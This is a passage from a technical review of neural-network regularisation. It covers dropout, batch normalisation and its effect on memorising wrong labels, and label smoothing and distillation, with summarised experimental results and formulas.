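| Fraction kept, ten identical inputs | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Dropout at $p = 0.5$ halves the influence of a lone input but reduces the combined influence of ten matching inputs by only 9%. It also discourages weights that cancel each other. Two identical inputs with weights of 3 and −2 give the same predictions as two with weights of 0.5 each, but dropout penalises the first pair 26 times as much.

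The formula doesn't apply unchanged to deep networks. Cross-entropy doesn't split neatly into a mean and a variance as squared error does. A hidden layer's inputs are activations from earlier layers, so training can change the penalty by changing those activations as well as the weights. Noise from one layer also passes through the non-linear units of the next. Srivastava and colleagues had no closed formula for this case, and noted that approximations developed for logistic regression rest on assumptions that hold less well with each added layer.

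### Error rates in 2014

Srivastava and colleagues reported these test errors for convolutional networks without data augmentation.

| Dataset | No dropout | Dropout in fully connected layers | Dropout in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.95% | 3.02% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 14.32% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 41.26% | 37.20% |

The CIFAR-10 figure without dropout comes from another group's carefully tuned network, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. A fairer test on MNIST used the same fully connected design with and without dropout. Adding dropout lowered the error from 1.62% to 1.25% when the network used weight decay, and from 1.35% to 1.05% when it used a cap on each unit's incoming weights. On ImageNet, Hinton and colleagues had cut the error from 48.6% to 42.4% by dropping half the units in a single layer.

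These results are now mainly of historical interest. The residual networks that Berta and colleagues trained with augmentation and weight decay had error rates of only 4–5% on CIFAR-10.

The benefit of dropout also depended on the amount of training data. Dropout gave no improvement with only 100 or 500 MNIST digits, because the network could fit them despite the noise. The gain grew with larger training sets, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem.

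### Dropout and memorisation

If dropout favours information that many units share, it should hinder memorising individual labels more than learning common patterns. Arpit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with various strengths of each regulariser, once on the real labels and once on random ones. They compared the final training accuracy on random labels, which measures memorisation, with the best validation accuracy on real labels.

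Dropout could substantially reduce memorisation with little loss of validation accuracy. Weight decay and Gaussian noise gave a worse trade-off between the two. Dropout worked best when combined with adversarial training, which adds training images altered slightly to change the network's prediction.

The linear example suggests a reason, though nobody has shown that it holds in these networks. Many units can respond to a pattern that thousands of ship images share, so the network can still detect the pattern when dropout removes some of those units. Fitting a label that applies to only one image may depend on a particular combination of units, which dropout will usually break up.

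Dropout slows memorisation but doesn't make it impossible. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images with random labels, using dropout and weight decay, and it still fitted most of the labels.

### How much dropout do noisy labels call for?

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, calculated exactly how dropout affects a simple network learning from noisy labels. A fixed "teacher" network with $M$ hidden units labels random inputs, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to the labels. A "student" network with $K$ hidden units learns from them by gradient descent on squared error, using each example only once. When the inputs have very many dimensions, a small set of equations describes all of training.

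Each student unit's weights have a part that matches the teacher and a part that is noise. Without dropout, all the units learn from the same examples and pick up similar noise, which adds up in the output. With dropout, they learn from partly different examples. At the start of training, the correlation between the noise in two units is equal to $p$, so at $p = 0.5$ much of the noise cancels in the output. However, each unit also gets fewer updates and matches the teacher less closely.

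Early in training, the best keep probability is the solution of

$$4(K-1)\,p^2 + 3p = \frac{2M}{\eta\,(M/3 + \sigma^2)},$$

or 1 if the solution is larger than 1. For two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, it is 0.91 without label noise, 0.49 with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and 0.34 with $\sigma^2 = 1$. More hidden units also call for more dropout. A well-chosen learning rate can do the same job, though: if $\eta$ and $p$ are both set to their best values, the best early choice is no dropout.

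The error then plateaus, with every student unit resembling all the teacher units equally. With a very small learning rate, the best $p$ here is always above 0.91, so dropout helps only a little. At larger learning rates, label noise lowers the best $p$ again.

Later the student units may specialise, each matching one particular teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco analysed this step for a student and teacher of the same size and a small learning rate, and found that specialisation happens only if $p$ is above a threshold. Heavy dropout keeps the network on the plateau, but this can still reduce error. In a simulation with strong label noise, a network with $p = 0.7$ that never specialised had a lower error than one with $p = 0.96$ that did. With moderate noise, the best $p$ depended on the length of training.

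Each example appears only once, so the student can't memorise a training set by going over it repeatedly. The theory explains how dropout limits the noise that a network absorbs from fresh data. Training over many epochs remains a topic for future work.

### What survives in very wide networks?

Much of the theory of dropout concerns its penalty on large weights. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) report that this penalty disappears in wide networks at practical learning rates. They studied networks whose output is the average of $n$ hidden units, trained by gradient descent on squared error, and separated three effects of dropout.

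- Propagation noise is the randomness that the mask adds to the prediction.
- Random updates occur because only the active units change in each step, and those units take larger steps.
- The penalty arises because the same mask affects both the prediction and the gradient.

Which of these remain as $n$ grows depends on how the keep probability and the learning rate change with $n$.

| Keep probability $p$ | Learning rate $\eta$ | Effects that remain |
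|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Random updates |
| Shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ | Shrinks in proportion to $p$ | Random updates |
| Fixed, or shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ | Shrinks faster than $p$ | None |
| Proportional to $1/n$ | Shrinks faster than $1/n$ | Penalty |
| Proportional to $1/n$ | Proportional to $1/n$ | All three |

Chizat and colleagues proved the first four cases and gave an informal argument for the last. The penalty fades because the output averages over many units. With 4,000 units and $p = 0.5$, about 2,000 are active at each step, and their average hardly depends on which ones are active. The penalty persists only if the number of active units stays limited as the network grows and the learning rate is so small that training becomes impractically slow. Anyone who wants the penalty can add it to the loss directly.

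They also tested the effects separately in a network with 4,000 hidden units that learned to distinguish two MNIST digits. Random updates alone did almost as well as ordinary dropout and seemed to account for all of its faster progress early in training. Adding propagation noise with an independent mask didn't help, and sometimes made performance worse.

Warde-Farley and colleagues found contrary evidence in an older experiment. They tested a very similar procedure, updating only the weights of a randomly thinned network but calculating the error from the full network's prediction. Across 50 combinations of training settings, this procedure did hardly better than training without dropout, while ordinary dropout was consistently better. Their networks had two hidden layers and learned all ten digits, so the theory for one hidden layer may not apply to them. It is still unclear how much of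 dropout's benefit comes from random updates.

### Dropout early, late or near the input

The effect of dropout also depends on the stage of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, trained small Vision Transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a set of patches, on ImageNet. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the gradients were smaller than without dropout, yet the weights moved further from their starting point because gradients from different mini-batches pointed in more similar directions. For about the first 1,000 steps, the gradients with dropout were also closer in direction to the gradient over the whole training set than those without it. After that, they were further from it.

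This suggested using dropout only at the start of training for networks too small to fit their training data well. For larger networks that overfit, Liu and colleagues tried the reverse, using stochastic depth only later in training. Stochastic depth is a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random.

| Network | Regulariser | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
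| ViT-Tiny | None | 3.033 | 76.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | Dropout throughout | 3.437 | 71.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | Dropout in first 50 epochs only | 2.991 | 76.7% |
| ViT-Base | None | 2.255 | 77.0% |
| ViT-Base | Stochastic depth throughout | 2.817 | 81.6% |
| ViT-Base | Stochastic depth after first 50 epochs | 2.808 | 82.3% |

Dropout throughout training lowered ViT-Tiny's accuracy by almost five points. Early dropout, which is applied only at the start of training, lowered its final training loss and raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The gain is small, but the figures are averages of three runs, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points. Early dropout did not help ViT-Base. It also stopped helping ViT-Tiny with batches of 8,192 images, whose gradients are already close to the gradient over the whole training set. This fits the explanation that early dropout works by making gradients more accurate.

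ViT-Base shows the more familiar pattern. Without stochastic depth, it had a much lower training loss but was 4.6 points less accurate on new images than with it. Delaying stochastic depth by 50 epochs raised accuracy by another 0.7 points.

Which layers use dropout also matters, especially for the test loss. In *Dropout Universality*, Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on CIFAR-10, keeping the average dropout rate at 0.1. With the same rate in every layer, the test loss rose by 32% between its minimum and epoch 75. With a rate of 0.3 in the first two layers and none in the others, the test loss rose by 4%, and accuracy kept improving, from 41.9% at epoch 29 to 42.9% at the end.

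At the end of training, test loss was 23% lower with dropout near the input than with uniform dropout, but accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points higher. The networks' lowest test losses during training differed by just 2%. Moving dropout towards the input therefore mostly reduced the late rise in loss, which early stopping would also have avoided. Fernandez Sarmiento used test results to choose between the arrangements, so these figures may slightly overstate the benefit. Vision Transformers benefited less, with final losses 4–7% lower.

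### Where vision models still use dropout

Dropout rates in vision models have fallen. Liu and colleagues note that early convolutional networks such as VGG used rates of 0.5 or more. Vision Transformers used 0.1 on ImageNet and no dropout in pretraining on the much larger JFT-300M dataset, and later models that learn from captions or unlabelled images often use none. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the best rate fell to zero when the dataset was large enough or the network small enough.

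Stochastic depth has remained more common. Its rate, for instance, is the only training setting that *ConvNeXt*'s designers adjust to the size of the model. *Growing to See* (2026) uses a rate of 0.1 to pretrain Vision Transformers on unlabelled images. For models that gain layers during training, raising the rate to 0.3 in the final stage worsened both of the paper's classification scores.

Dropout is still a standard baseline for new regularisers. *Explicit Dropout* (2026), for example, compares a deterministic alternative with conventional dropout in Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

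Dropout has had mixed results in fine-tuning. Hinton and colleagues reduced a pretrained MNIST network's test errors from 118 to 92 by fine-tuning it with dropout and a small learning rate. In *Classification of SARS-CoV-2 Variants through The Epistatical Circos Plots* (2026), adding dropout to the final classifier of five pretrained convolutional networks lowered their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.5–1.5%. The paper attributes this to pretraining having already provided enough regularisation, and its final models don't use dropout.

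## Does batch normalisation reduce overfitting?

When Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation to an ImageNet classifier, they found they could remove dropout without increasing overfitting, and concluded that batch normalisation is a regulariser. Later experiments support a modest regularising effect on test accuracy. But networks with batch normalisation memorise wrong labels faster than networks without it.

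### The computation

A unit has one value $x_i$ for each of the $m$ images in a mini-batch. Batch normalisation computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of these values, then shifts and rescales each one:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its weights, so it can restore the original scale if that lowers the loss. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are calculated over every position in every image of the batch.

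Suppose a unit has the value 6 for a photograph of a cat, and the photograph appears in a different batch of four in each of two epochs. To keep the example simple, the weights stay the same.

| | Values in the batch | Mean | Variance | Cat's normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Second batch | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 8 | 2.5 | −1.26 |
| Test time | | 6.5 | 5 | −0.22 |

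The normalised value changes sign only because the other three images are different. In most image classifiers, the next step sets negative values to zero. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the unit would then output a positive value for the cat in the first batch and zero in the second.

At test time, a prediction shouldn't depend on which other pictures are in the batch. The network therefore uses a fixed mean and variance, averaged over many training batches. In the table, the average variance of 3.75 is multiplied by $m/(m-1)$, or 4/3, because small samples underestimate the variance.

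### Noise from the rest of the batch

Each image appears with different images in its mini-batch over the course of training, which adds noise to its activations and may make it harder for the network to fit that image exactly. Ioffe and Szegedy found some support for this. Validation accuracy rose by about 1% when they shuffled the training set more thoroughly, so that the same images no longer kept appearing together. They also got better results after cutting weight decay to a fifth of its previous strength.

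Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, worked out what the noise does on average in a single layer. Training with batch statistics is approximately the same as training with fixed statistics plus a penalty $\zeta\gamma^2$, where

$$\zeta = \frac{\rho + 2}{8m}\,I + \frac{1}{2m}\,\bar{s}.$$

The $I$ term comes from noise in the batch's standard deviation. It depends on $\rho$, which measures how heavy the tails of the unit's values are, and on $I$, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to $\gamma$. The $\bar{s}$ term comes from noise in the batch's mean. The value of $\bar{s}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for units with larger outputs. Both terms are proportional to $1/m$, so raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 cuts the penalty to about an eighth.

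An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 behaved as this formula predicts. Its validation loss was much higher and its accuracy lower with batches of 1,024 than with batches of 128, although Luo and colleagues had scaled up the learning rate to match. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 reversed much of this decline. In another test, they removed batch normalisation from a trained network and adjusted the weights to compensate. When they continued training with a small learning rate, training loss fell but validation loss rose.

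Changing the batch size also changes the noise in the gradients, which could itself affect accuracy. Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this by computing every gradient from 256 images but normalising the images in smaller groups. If a unit's values are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of a group's mean is $1/\sqrt{N}$ times that of the values, where $N$ is the group size. This factor is 0.06 for a group of 256 images and 0.25 for a group of 16.

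A drawback of small groups is that each image in a group of 16 noticeably affects the mean and variance used to normalise it during training, but not at test time. In a further version, Kosson and colleagues therefore normalised over the whole batch and added noise calculated from randomly drawn groups of 16.

| Test accuracy | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
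| Normalised over all 256 images | 77.1% | 92.2% | 77.4% |
| Normalised in groups of 16 | 78.2% | 92.7% | 76.9% |
| All 256 images, plus noise from groups of 16 | 78.8% | 93.0% | 77.6% |

Adding the noise separately improved accuracy on all three datasets. The gain on ImageNet was only 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for less noise (from groups of 64). The noise also improved the accuracy of a ResNet with no normalisation layers, by 1.9 points without data augmentation and 0.6 points with it. A regulariser should help more when the training data is less varied, so this supports the idea that batch noise reduces overfitting. On CIFAR-100, none of four kinds of dropout matched the gain from normalising in groups.

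### Or is it the learning rate?

*Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) instead attributes both the faster training and the better generalisation to a higher learning rate. Without batch normalisation, large steps can make activations grow uncontrollably from layer to layer. Batch normalisation corrects the activations at every layer, which permits the higher learning rate.

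The original ImageNet results fit this account well. Adding batch normalisation alone raised validation accuracy from 72.2% to 72.7%. Several further changes to training, including a learning rate five times higher, brought it to 73.0%. Raising the learning rate to 30 times its original value, with nothing else changed, brought it to 74.8%. The higher learning rate thus accounted for most of the total gain.

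Batch noise still seems to have its own effect, because Kosson and colleagues kept the learning rate the same when they changed the group size. But comparing networks with and without batch normalisation measures the effects of noise and learning rate together, and the effect of noise may be smaller.

### Faster fitting of wrong labels

Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, found that batch normalisation made wrong labels easier to memorise, whereas a method that prevented overfitting in general should make them harder to memorise. They trained LeNet, DenseNet and three sizes of ResNet, each with and without batch normalisation, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They gave randomly chosen wrong labels to between 5% and 30% of the training images. They trained all networks for 200 epochs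 with Adam and batches of 256, without augmentation or dropout, and averaged the results over five runs.

The networks with batch normalisation fitted more of the wrong labels on every dataset and at every noise level. The difference grew with the share of wrong labels, most clearly on CIFAR-10. With a learning rate ten times higher, batch normalisation still increased memorisation in 18 of 20 comparisons. Doan and colleagues also mixed images from other datasets into CIFAR-10. The networks with batch normalisation fitted these images too, while the networks without it were about 3% less accurate on them.

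Batch normalisation speeds up all learning, so these networks might just have been further along in training. To test this, Doan and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same number of training steps, the same test loss, or similar general performance. In most of these comparisons, the network with batch normalisation had still memorised more wrong labels. Matching by test loss is an imperfect control, because an early checkpoint can have the same loss as a late one.

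They also measured memorisation with a membership-inference attack, a method for identifying which images a network trained on. They trained 32 similar networks on different selections of images to learn how a network's output for an image depends on whether that image was in its training set. The score (AUC) is the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50%.

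| CIFAR-10 training set | Increase in score with batch normalisation |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | at least 1% |
| 1% atypical images | at least 3% |
| 5% atypical images | at least 4% |
| Some wrong labels | about 5% |

The increase remained when the networks were equally accurate on clean data. It was smallest on the original dataset, which suggests that batch normalisation mainly affects memorisation of unusual images.

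Zhang and colleagues found that a network without batch normalisation fitted random labels as well as one with it. Doan's results may differ because the networks trained at a low, fixed learning rate, and the slower ones may not have finished learning after 200 epochs.

### The amplification factor

Doan and colleagues' theory is also about speed. It follows one unit whose output feeds a two-class classifier, with a batch in which the network has already fitted every image except one. Each training step increases that image's margin in favour of its assigned label. If the image has little in common with the rest of the batch, batch normalisation multiplies the increase by approximately

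$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2 \kappa^2, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{1 + t^2}{m},$$

where $t$ is the image's normalised value. The ratio $\gamma/\sigma$ is squared because it affects both the size of the weight update and the effect of the new weights on the logit. The factor $\kappa$ is below 1 because an outlier shifts the batch mean and variance in ways that partly cancel its own update.

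With $\gamma = 1$ and a batch of 256, an image five standard deviations from the mean has a $\kappa$ of 0.90. Its margin grows 3.2 times as fast as without batch normalisation if $\sigma = 0.5$, but only a fifth as fast if $\sigma = 2$.

Doan and colleagues argue that $\gamma/\sigma$ tends to rise when the data contain outliers. The gradient for $\gamma$ adds up each image's remaining error times its normalised value. Ordinary images contribute almost nothing once the network has fitted them, whereas an outlier has both a large error and a large normalised value. If the classifier already links the unit to the outlier's label, $\gamma$ increases and the network fits that label faster. $\sigma$ depends mostly on the ordinary images. In a batch of 256, even an image five standard deviations from the mean accounts for only about 10% of the variance.

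The argument about $\gamma$, not the formula alone, explains why outliers should benefit more than other images. The formula applies to any image the network has not yet fitted, and $\kappa$ is slightly larger for an ordinary image than for an outlier.

The ratio also has no absolute meaning. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles $\sigma$ and halves $\gamma/\sigma$, but the network's predictions stay the same because the normalisation cancels the change. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this, and instead compare networks with matching starting weights and check whether the ratio rises with the share of wrong labels.

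Their proposed regulariser, BNReg, penalises the ratio in every batch-normalised layer:

$$J = \alpha \sum_i \ell_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \log\left(\frac{\gamma_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

Here $i$ numbers the training images, $j$ numbers the layers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between fitting the labels and limiting the ratio. In their tests, BNReg cut accuracy on wrong labels from 100% to near 0% in most cases, while accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed close to 100%. It reduced memorisation more than dropout did, and for LeNet it lowered the membership-inference score more than removing batch normalisation did.

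These results support the idea that the ratio matters, but they may have another explanation. Training might also lower the penalty by enlarging the weights that feed into the normalisation, which raises $\sigma$ without changing any prediction. Ioffe and Szegedy showed that, with batch normalisation, larger weights receive smaller gradients, so BNReg may work partly by slowing learning.

### Better accuracy with more memorisation

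A network can memorise more wrong labels and still classify new images more accurately. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, batch normalisation increased both memorisation and test accuracy, though test accuracy rose less. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová showed with deep networks that fitting a few odd images need not lower test accuracy.

The two effects probably also come from different parts of the method. Normalisation speeds up training, while the noise comes from using other images to compute the mean and variance. Doan and colleagues also tested layer, group and instance normalisation, which compute their statistics within a single image and so have no batch noise. All three increased memorisation compared with no normalisation. Batch normalisation increased memorisation at every batch size they tried, so the stronger noise in smaller batches did not cancel the effect.

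The evidence on regularisation and the evidence on memorisation are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Kosson and colleagues compared normalised networks with different amounts of noise and found that more noise could improve accuracy. Doan and colleagues compared networks with and without normalisation and found that the normalised ones fitted unusual images sooner. An engineer who adds batch normalisation to a network trained on noisy labels may therefore need to stop training earlier.

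### Dropout before batch normalisation

Batch normalisation and dropout can interfere with each other, so Ioffe and Szegedy's success in removing dropout doesn't prove that batch normalisation replaces it. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces the interference to the difference between training and testing.

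Dividing the kept activations by the keep probability $p$ during training preserves their mean but increases their variance. For activations with mean $c$ and variance $v$, the variance at test time divided by the variance in training is

$$\frac{v}{(c^2 + v)/p - c^2}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $c = 1$ and $v = 1$, the variance is 3 in training and 1 at test time. A batch normalisation layer placed directly after dropout stores the training variance of 3, so at test time it divides the activations by $\sqrt{3}$ and outputs a variance of 1/3 instead of 1. Later layers then receive activations on a different scale than in training, and the mismatch can grow through a deep network.

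Li and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-100 with a dropout rate of 0.5. They then kept the weights fixed and re-estimated the stored means and variances by passing the training images through the network in test mode.

| Test error on CIFAR-100 | No dropout | Dropout directly before batch normalisation | Same network, statistics re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.7% | 32.5% | 26.6% |
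| DenseNet | 22.6% | 31.5% | 27.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 19.2% | 21.1% | 20.7% |
| ResNeXt | 17.8% | 19.0% | 18.2% |

Re-estimating the statistics recovered about half of DenseNet's lost accuracy without further training, so the variance shift was a major cause. It was probably not the only cause, since all four networks still did worse than they did without dropout.

The simplest remedy is to use dropout only after the last batch normalisation layer. Li and colleagues reduced the ImageNet error of three large networks by about 0.2 percentage points each by applying dropout at a rate of 0.2 just before the final classifier. They also tried multiplying each activation by $1 + r$, where $r$ is a random number between $-b$ and $b$. For activations with mean zero and $b = 0.1$, the variance ratio is 0.997, against 0.9 for dropout at a rate of 0.1. However, the ratio is closer to 1 because the noise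 is much weaker, with a variance of 0.003 against 0.11 for dropout. At the best settings, most of the networks gained 0.1–0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

Li and colleagues also concluded that the shift is smaller when a wide layer of weights separates dropout from batch normalisation. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, showed that width helps only if the average weight differs from zero. They recommend placing dropout inside a residual block, after its last batch normalisation and before its last weight layer. The shortcut connection then adds activations from before the block, which makes the shift proportionally smaller. If the block's own output has a variance of 2 in training and 1 at test time, and the shortcut adds 3 to both, the ratio of test variance to training variance rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

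## What do soft targets change in training?

Soft targets change only the labels, whereas dropout and batch normalisation act on a network's activations. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is still the predicted probability minus the target probability, $p_k - y_k$. This derivative is zero when the two probabilities are equal, so the choice of target determines whether it can reach zero at finite logits.

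### A finite gap between the logits

Under a hard label, the two are never equal for finite logits, so the gap between the correct logit and the others keeps growing. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, saw two problems with this. A network that learns to give every training label full probability may generalise poorly, and large gaps between logits make it harder for the network to adapt, because the gradient on each logit can never exceed 1 in size. They proposed label smoothing, which takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability and spreads it equally over all $K$ classes:

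$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With 10 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient vanishes when the network predicts these probabilities. The correct logit then exceeds every other logit by $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, or about 4.5.

| Gap between correct logit and the others | Probability of correct class | Derivative, hard label | Derivative, label smoothing |
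|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.451 | −0.549 | −0.459 |
| 4 | 0.858 | −0.142 | −0.052 |
| 4.5 | 0.910 | −0.090 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.978 | −0.022 | +0.068 |
| 8 | 0.997 | −0.003 | +0.087 |

Once the correct logit exceeds the others by more than 4.5, label smoothing pushes it back down. The loss is 0.50 even when the prediction matches the target perfectly, so training losses with and without smoothing aren't comparable.

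For $K$ classes and smoothing $\alpha$, the gap is $\ln(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha)$. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 6.8 for 100 classes and 9.1 for 1,000, so smoothing restrains the logits much less on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has 10.

Szegedy and colleagues derived label smoothing from a method that, in each training step, replaces the label with a randomly drawn class with probability $\alpha$. Label smoothing directly uses the average target that this method would produce over many steps.

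Smoothing also pulls the logits of the wrong classes towards each other. If a network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.06 for dog and 0.001 for ship, the derivatives of the loss with respect to those logits are 0.05 and −0.009. Training therefore lowers the dog logit and raises the ship logit, even though a cat looks more like a dog than a ship. This tends to erase information about which classes are similar.

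### Accuracy and calibration

The gains in accuracy are small. On ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.1$, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the error of an Inception network from 23.1% to 22.8%. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared three networks trained with hard labels and with $\alpha = 0.1$. With smoothing, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 86.7% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, rose from 72.1% to 72.7% for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% for Inception-v4 on ImageNet. The two CIFAR figures have margins of 0.2–0.3 points, so only the CIFAR-100 result suggests an improvement.

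Calibration improved far more. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's expected calibration error fell from 0.150 with hard labels to 0.024 with $\alpha = 0.05$. On ImageNet it fell from 0.071 to 0.035 with $\alpha = 0.1$, a value that Müller and colleagues hadn't tuned extensively. But temperature scaling the hard-label networks after training did at least as well, with errors of 0.021 on CIFAR-100 and 0.022 on ImageNet, so better calibration alone doesn't require soft targets.

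The results for soft targets are less favourable on test loss. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, measured test loss before and after temperature scaling for networks trained with each kind of label.

| Network and dataset | Hard labels, before scaling | Label smoothing, before scaling | Hard labels, after scaling | Label smoothing, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
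| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.219 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.183 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.849 | 0.895 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 1.470 | 1.482 | 1.442 | 1.456 |

Before scaling, label smoothing had the lower loss for both WideResNets. After scaling, it had the higher loss in all five cases, though on TinyImageNet the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Horowitz and Gal chose every checkpoint by validation loss, which already limits overconfidence under hard labels, so smoothing had less overconfidence to correct than in a full-length run. Müller and colleagues had similarly found that smoothing improved a translation model's calibration but gave a higher loss than hard labels at every temperature they tried.

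Part of the reason is that, with label smoothing, predicting the true probabilities doesn't minimise the expected loss. Suppose a blurred picture has a 0.6 probability of being a cat and 0.4 of being a dog. With hard labels, the best prediction is 0.6 and 0.4. With label smoothing, 10 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 0.55 for cat, 0.37 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. Temperature scaling can't recover the true probabilities. For example, a temperature of 0.5 nearly eliminates the eight small probabilities, but it also raises cat to 0.69. Label smoothing may also lose information that helps separate the classes, which no temperature could restore.

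The size of $\alpha$ matters too. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, varied it for a WideResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As $\alpha$ increased, calibration error fell to a minimum and then rose, because too much smoothing makes the network underconfident. At the best-calibrated setting, accuracy was always higher than with hard labels. But at every setting the network became worse at detecting images from other datasets, and larger values of $\alpha$ did more harm. A common way to teach a network to detect unfamiliar images is to train it to spread its probability evenly across the classes when it is given one. Label smoothing trains it to spread some of its probability this way on familiar images, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart.

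### Where else the extra probability can come from

Label smoothing gives a ship as large a share of a cat's target as a dog. Other methods keep the mixture but replace the equal shares with a distribution $r$ that depends on the image or its class:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\, r$$

| Method | Source of the extra probability | Target differs by |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Equal shares for all classes | Class (only in which entry is largest) |
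| Distillation | Predictions of a separate, trained teacher | Image |
| Bootstrapping | The network's current prediction | Image |
| Early-learning regularisation | Running average of the network's past predictions, in an added loss term | Image |
| SoftTarget regularisation | Running average of the network's past predictions | Image |
| Online label smoothing | Average prediction for the class in the previous epoch | Class |
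| Label Smoothing++ | Shares learned during training | Class |

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student network on soft targets produced by a teacher network. A well-trained teacher may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. The student can learn from these ratios how the teacher generalises, which it can't learn from a hard label.

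However, probabilities close to zero have almost no effect on the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided the logits of both the teacher and the student by a temperature above 1. A teacher with logits of 10, 5 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 1, but 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at a temperature of 5. The higher temperature also shrinks the gradients roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, so the researchers multiplied the soft-target loss by $T^2$ to keep its weight relative to the hard-label loss roughly constant.

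On MNIST, a network trained without other regularisation made 146 test errors with hard labels and 74 when it also had to match a teacher network's soft targets. The teacher was trained with dropout and on shifted copies of the digits. The student was trained only on unshifted digits, so it gained some of the benefit of the shifted copies through the soft targets alone.

To show that soft targets can act as a regulariser, Hinton and colleagues trained a speech-recognition network on 3% of the available data. With hard labels, its test accuracy was 44.5%, even with early stopping. With soft targets, it reached 57.0% without early stopping, close to the 58.9% that hard labels gave on the full dataset. The soft targets came from a teacher network trained on the full dataset, so they carried information from the other 97% of the data. The experiment shows how much soft targets can convey, but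 a network that has to produce its own targets from the same small dataset would not have this extra information.

### Using the network's own predictions

Bootstrapping changes the training targets without using a teacher network. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), Reed, Lee and colleagues mixed each training label with the current network's prediction, so that a confident prediction could partly offset a wrong label. One version uses all the predicted probabilities, and another uses only the top class.

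With the predicted probabilities, the effect is smaller than it looks. If the optimiser treats the target as fixed during a step, the gradient on the logits is

$$p - \bigl[(1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\, p\bigr] = (1-\gamma)(p - y),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of the prediction. This is the hard-label gradient multiplied by a constant, so the network heads for the same place in smaller steps. If the gradient also passes through the prediction inside the target, the loss gains a term that rewards confident predictions, which Aghajanyan identifies with an older method called minimum entropy regularisation. To hold a network back from its hard labels, the prediction has to come from another time or from other images.

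Early-learning regularisation uses predictions from earlier in training. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, kept a running average $t$ of the network's predictions for each training image. They left the hard label in place and added a term to the loss:

$$\ell = -\log p_y + \lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_k p_k t_k\Bigr)$$

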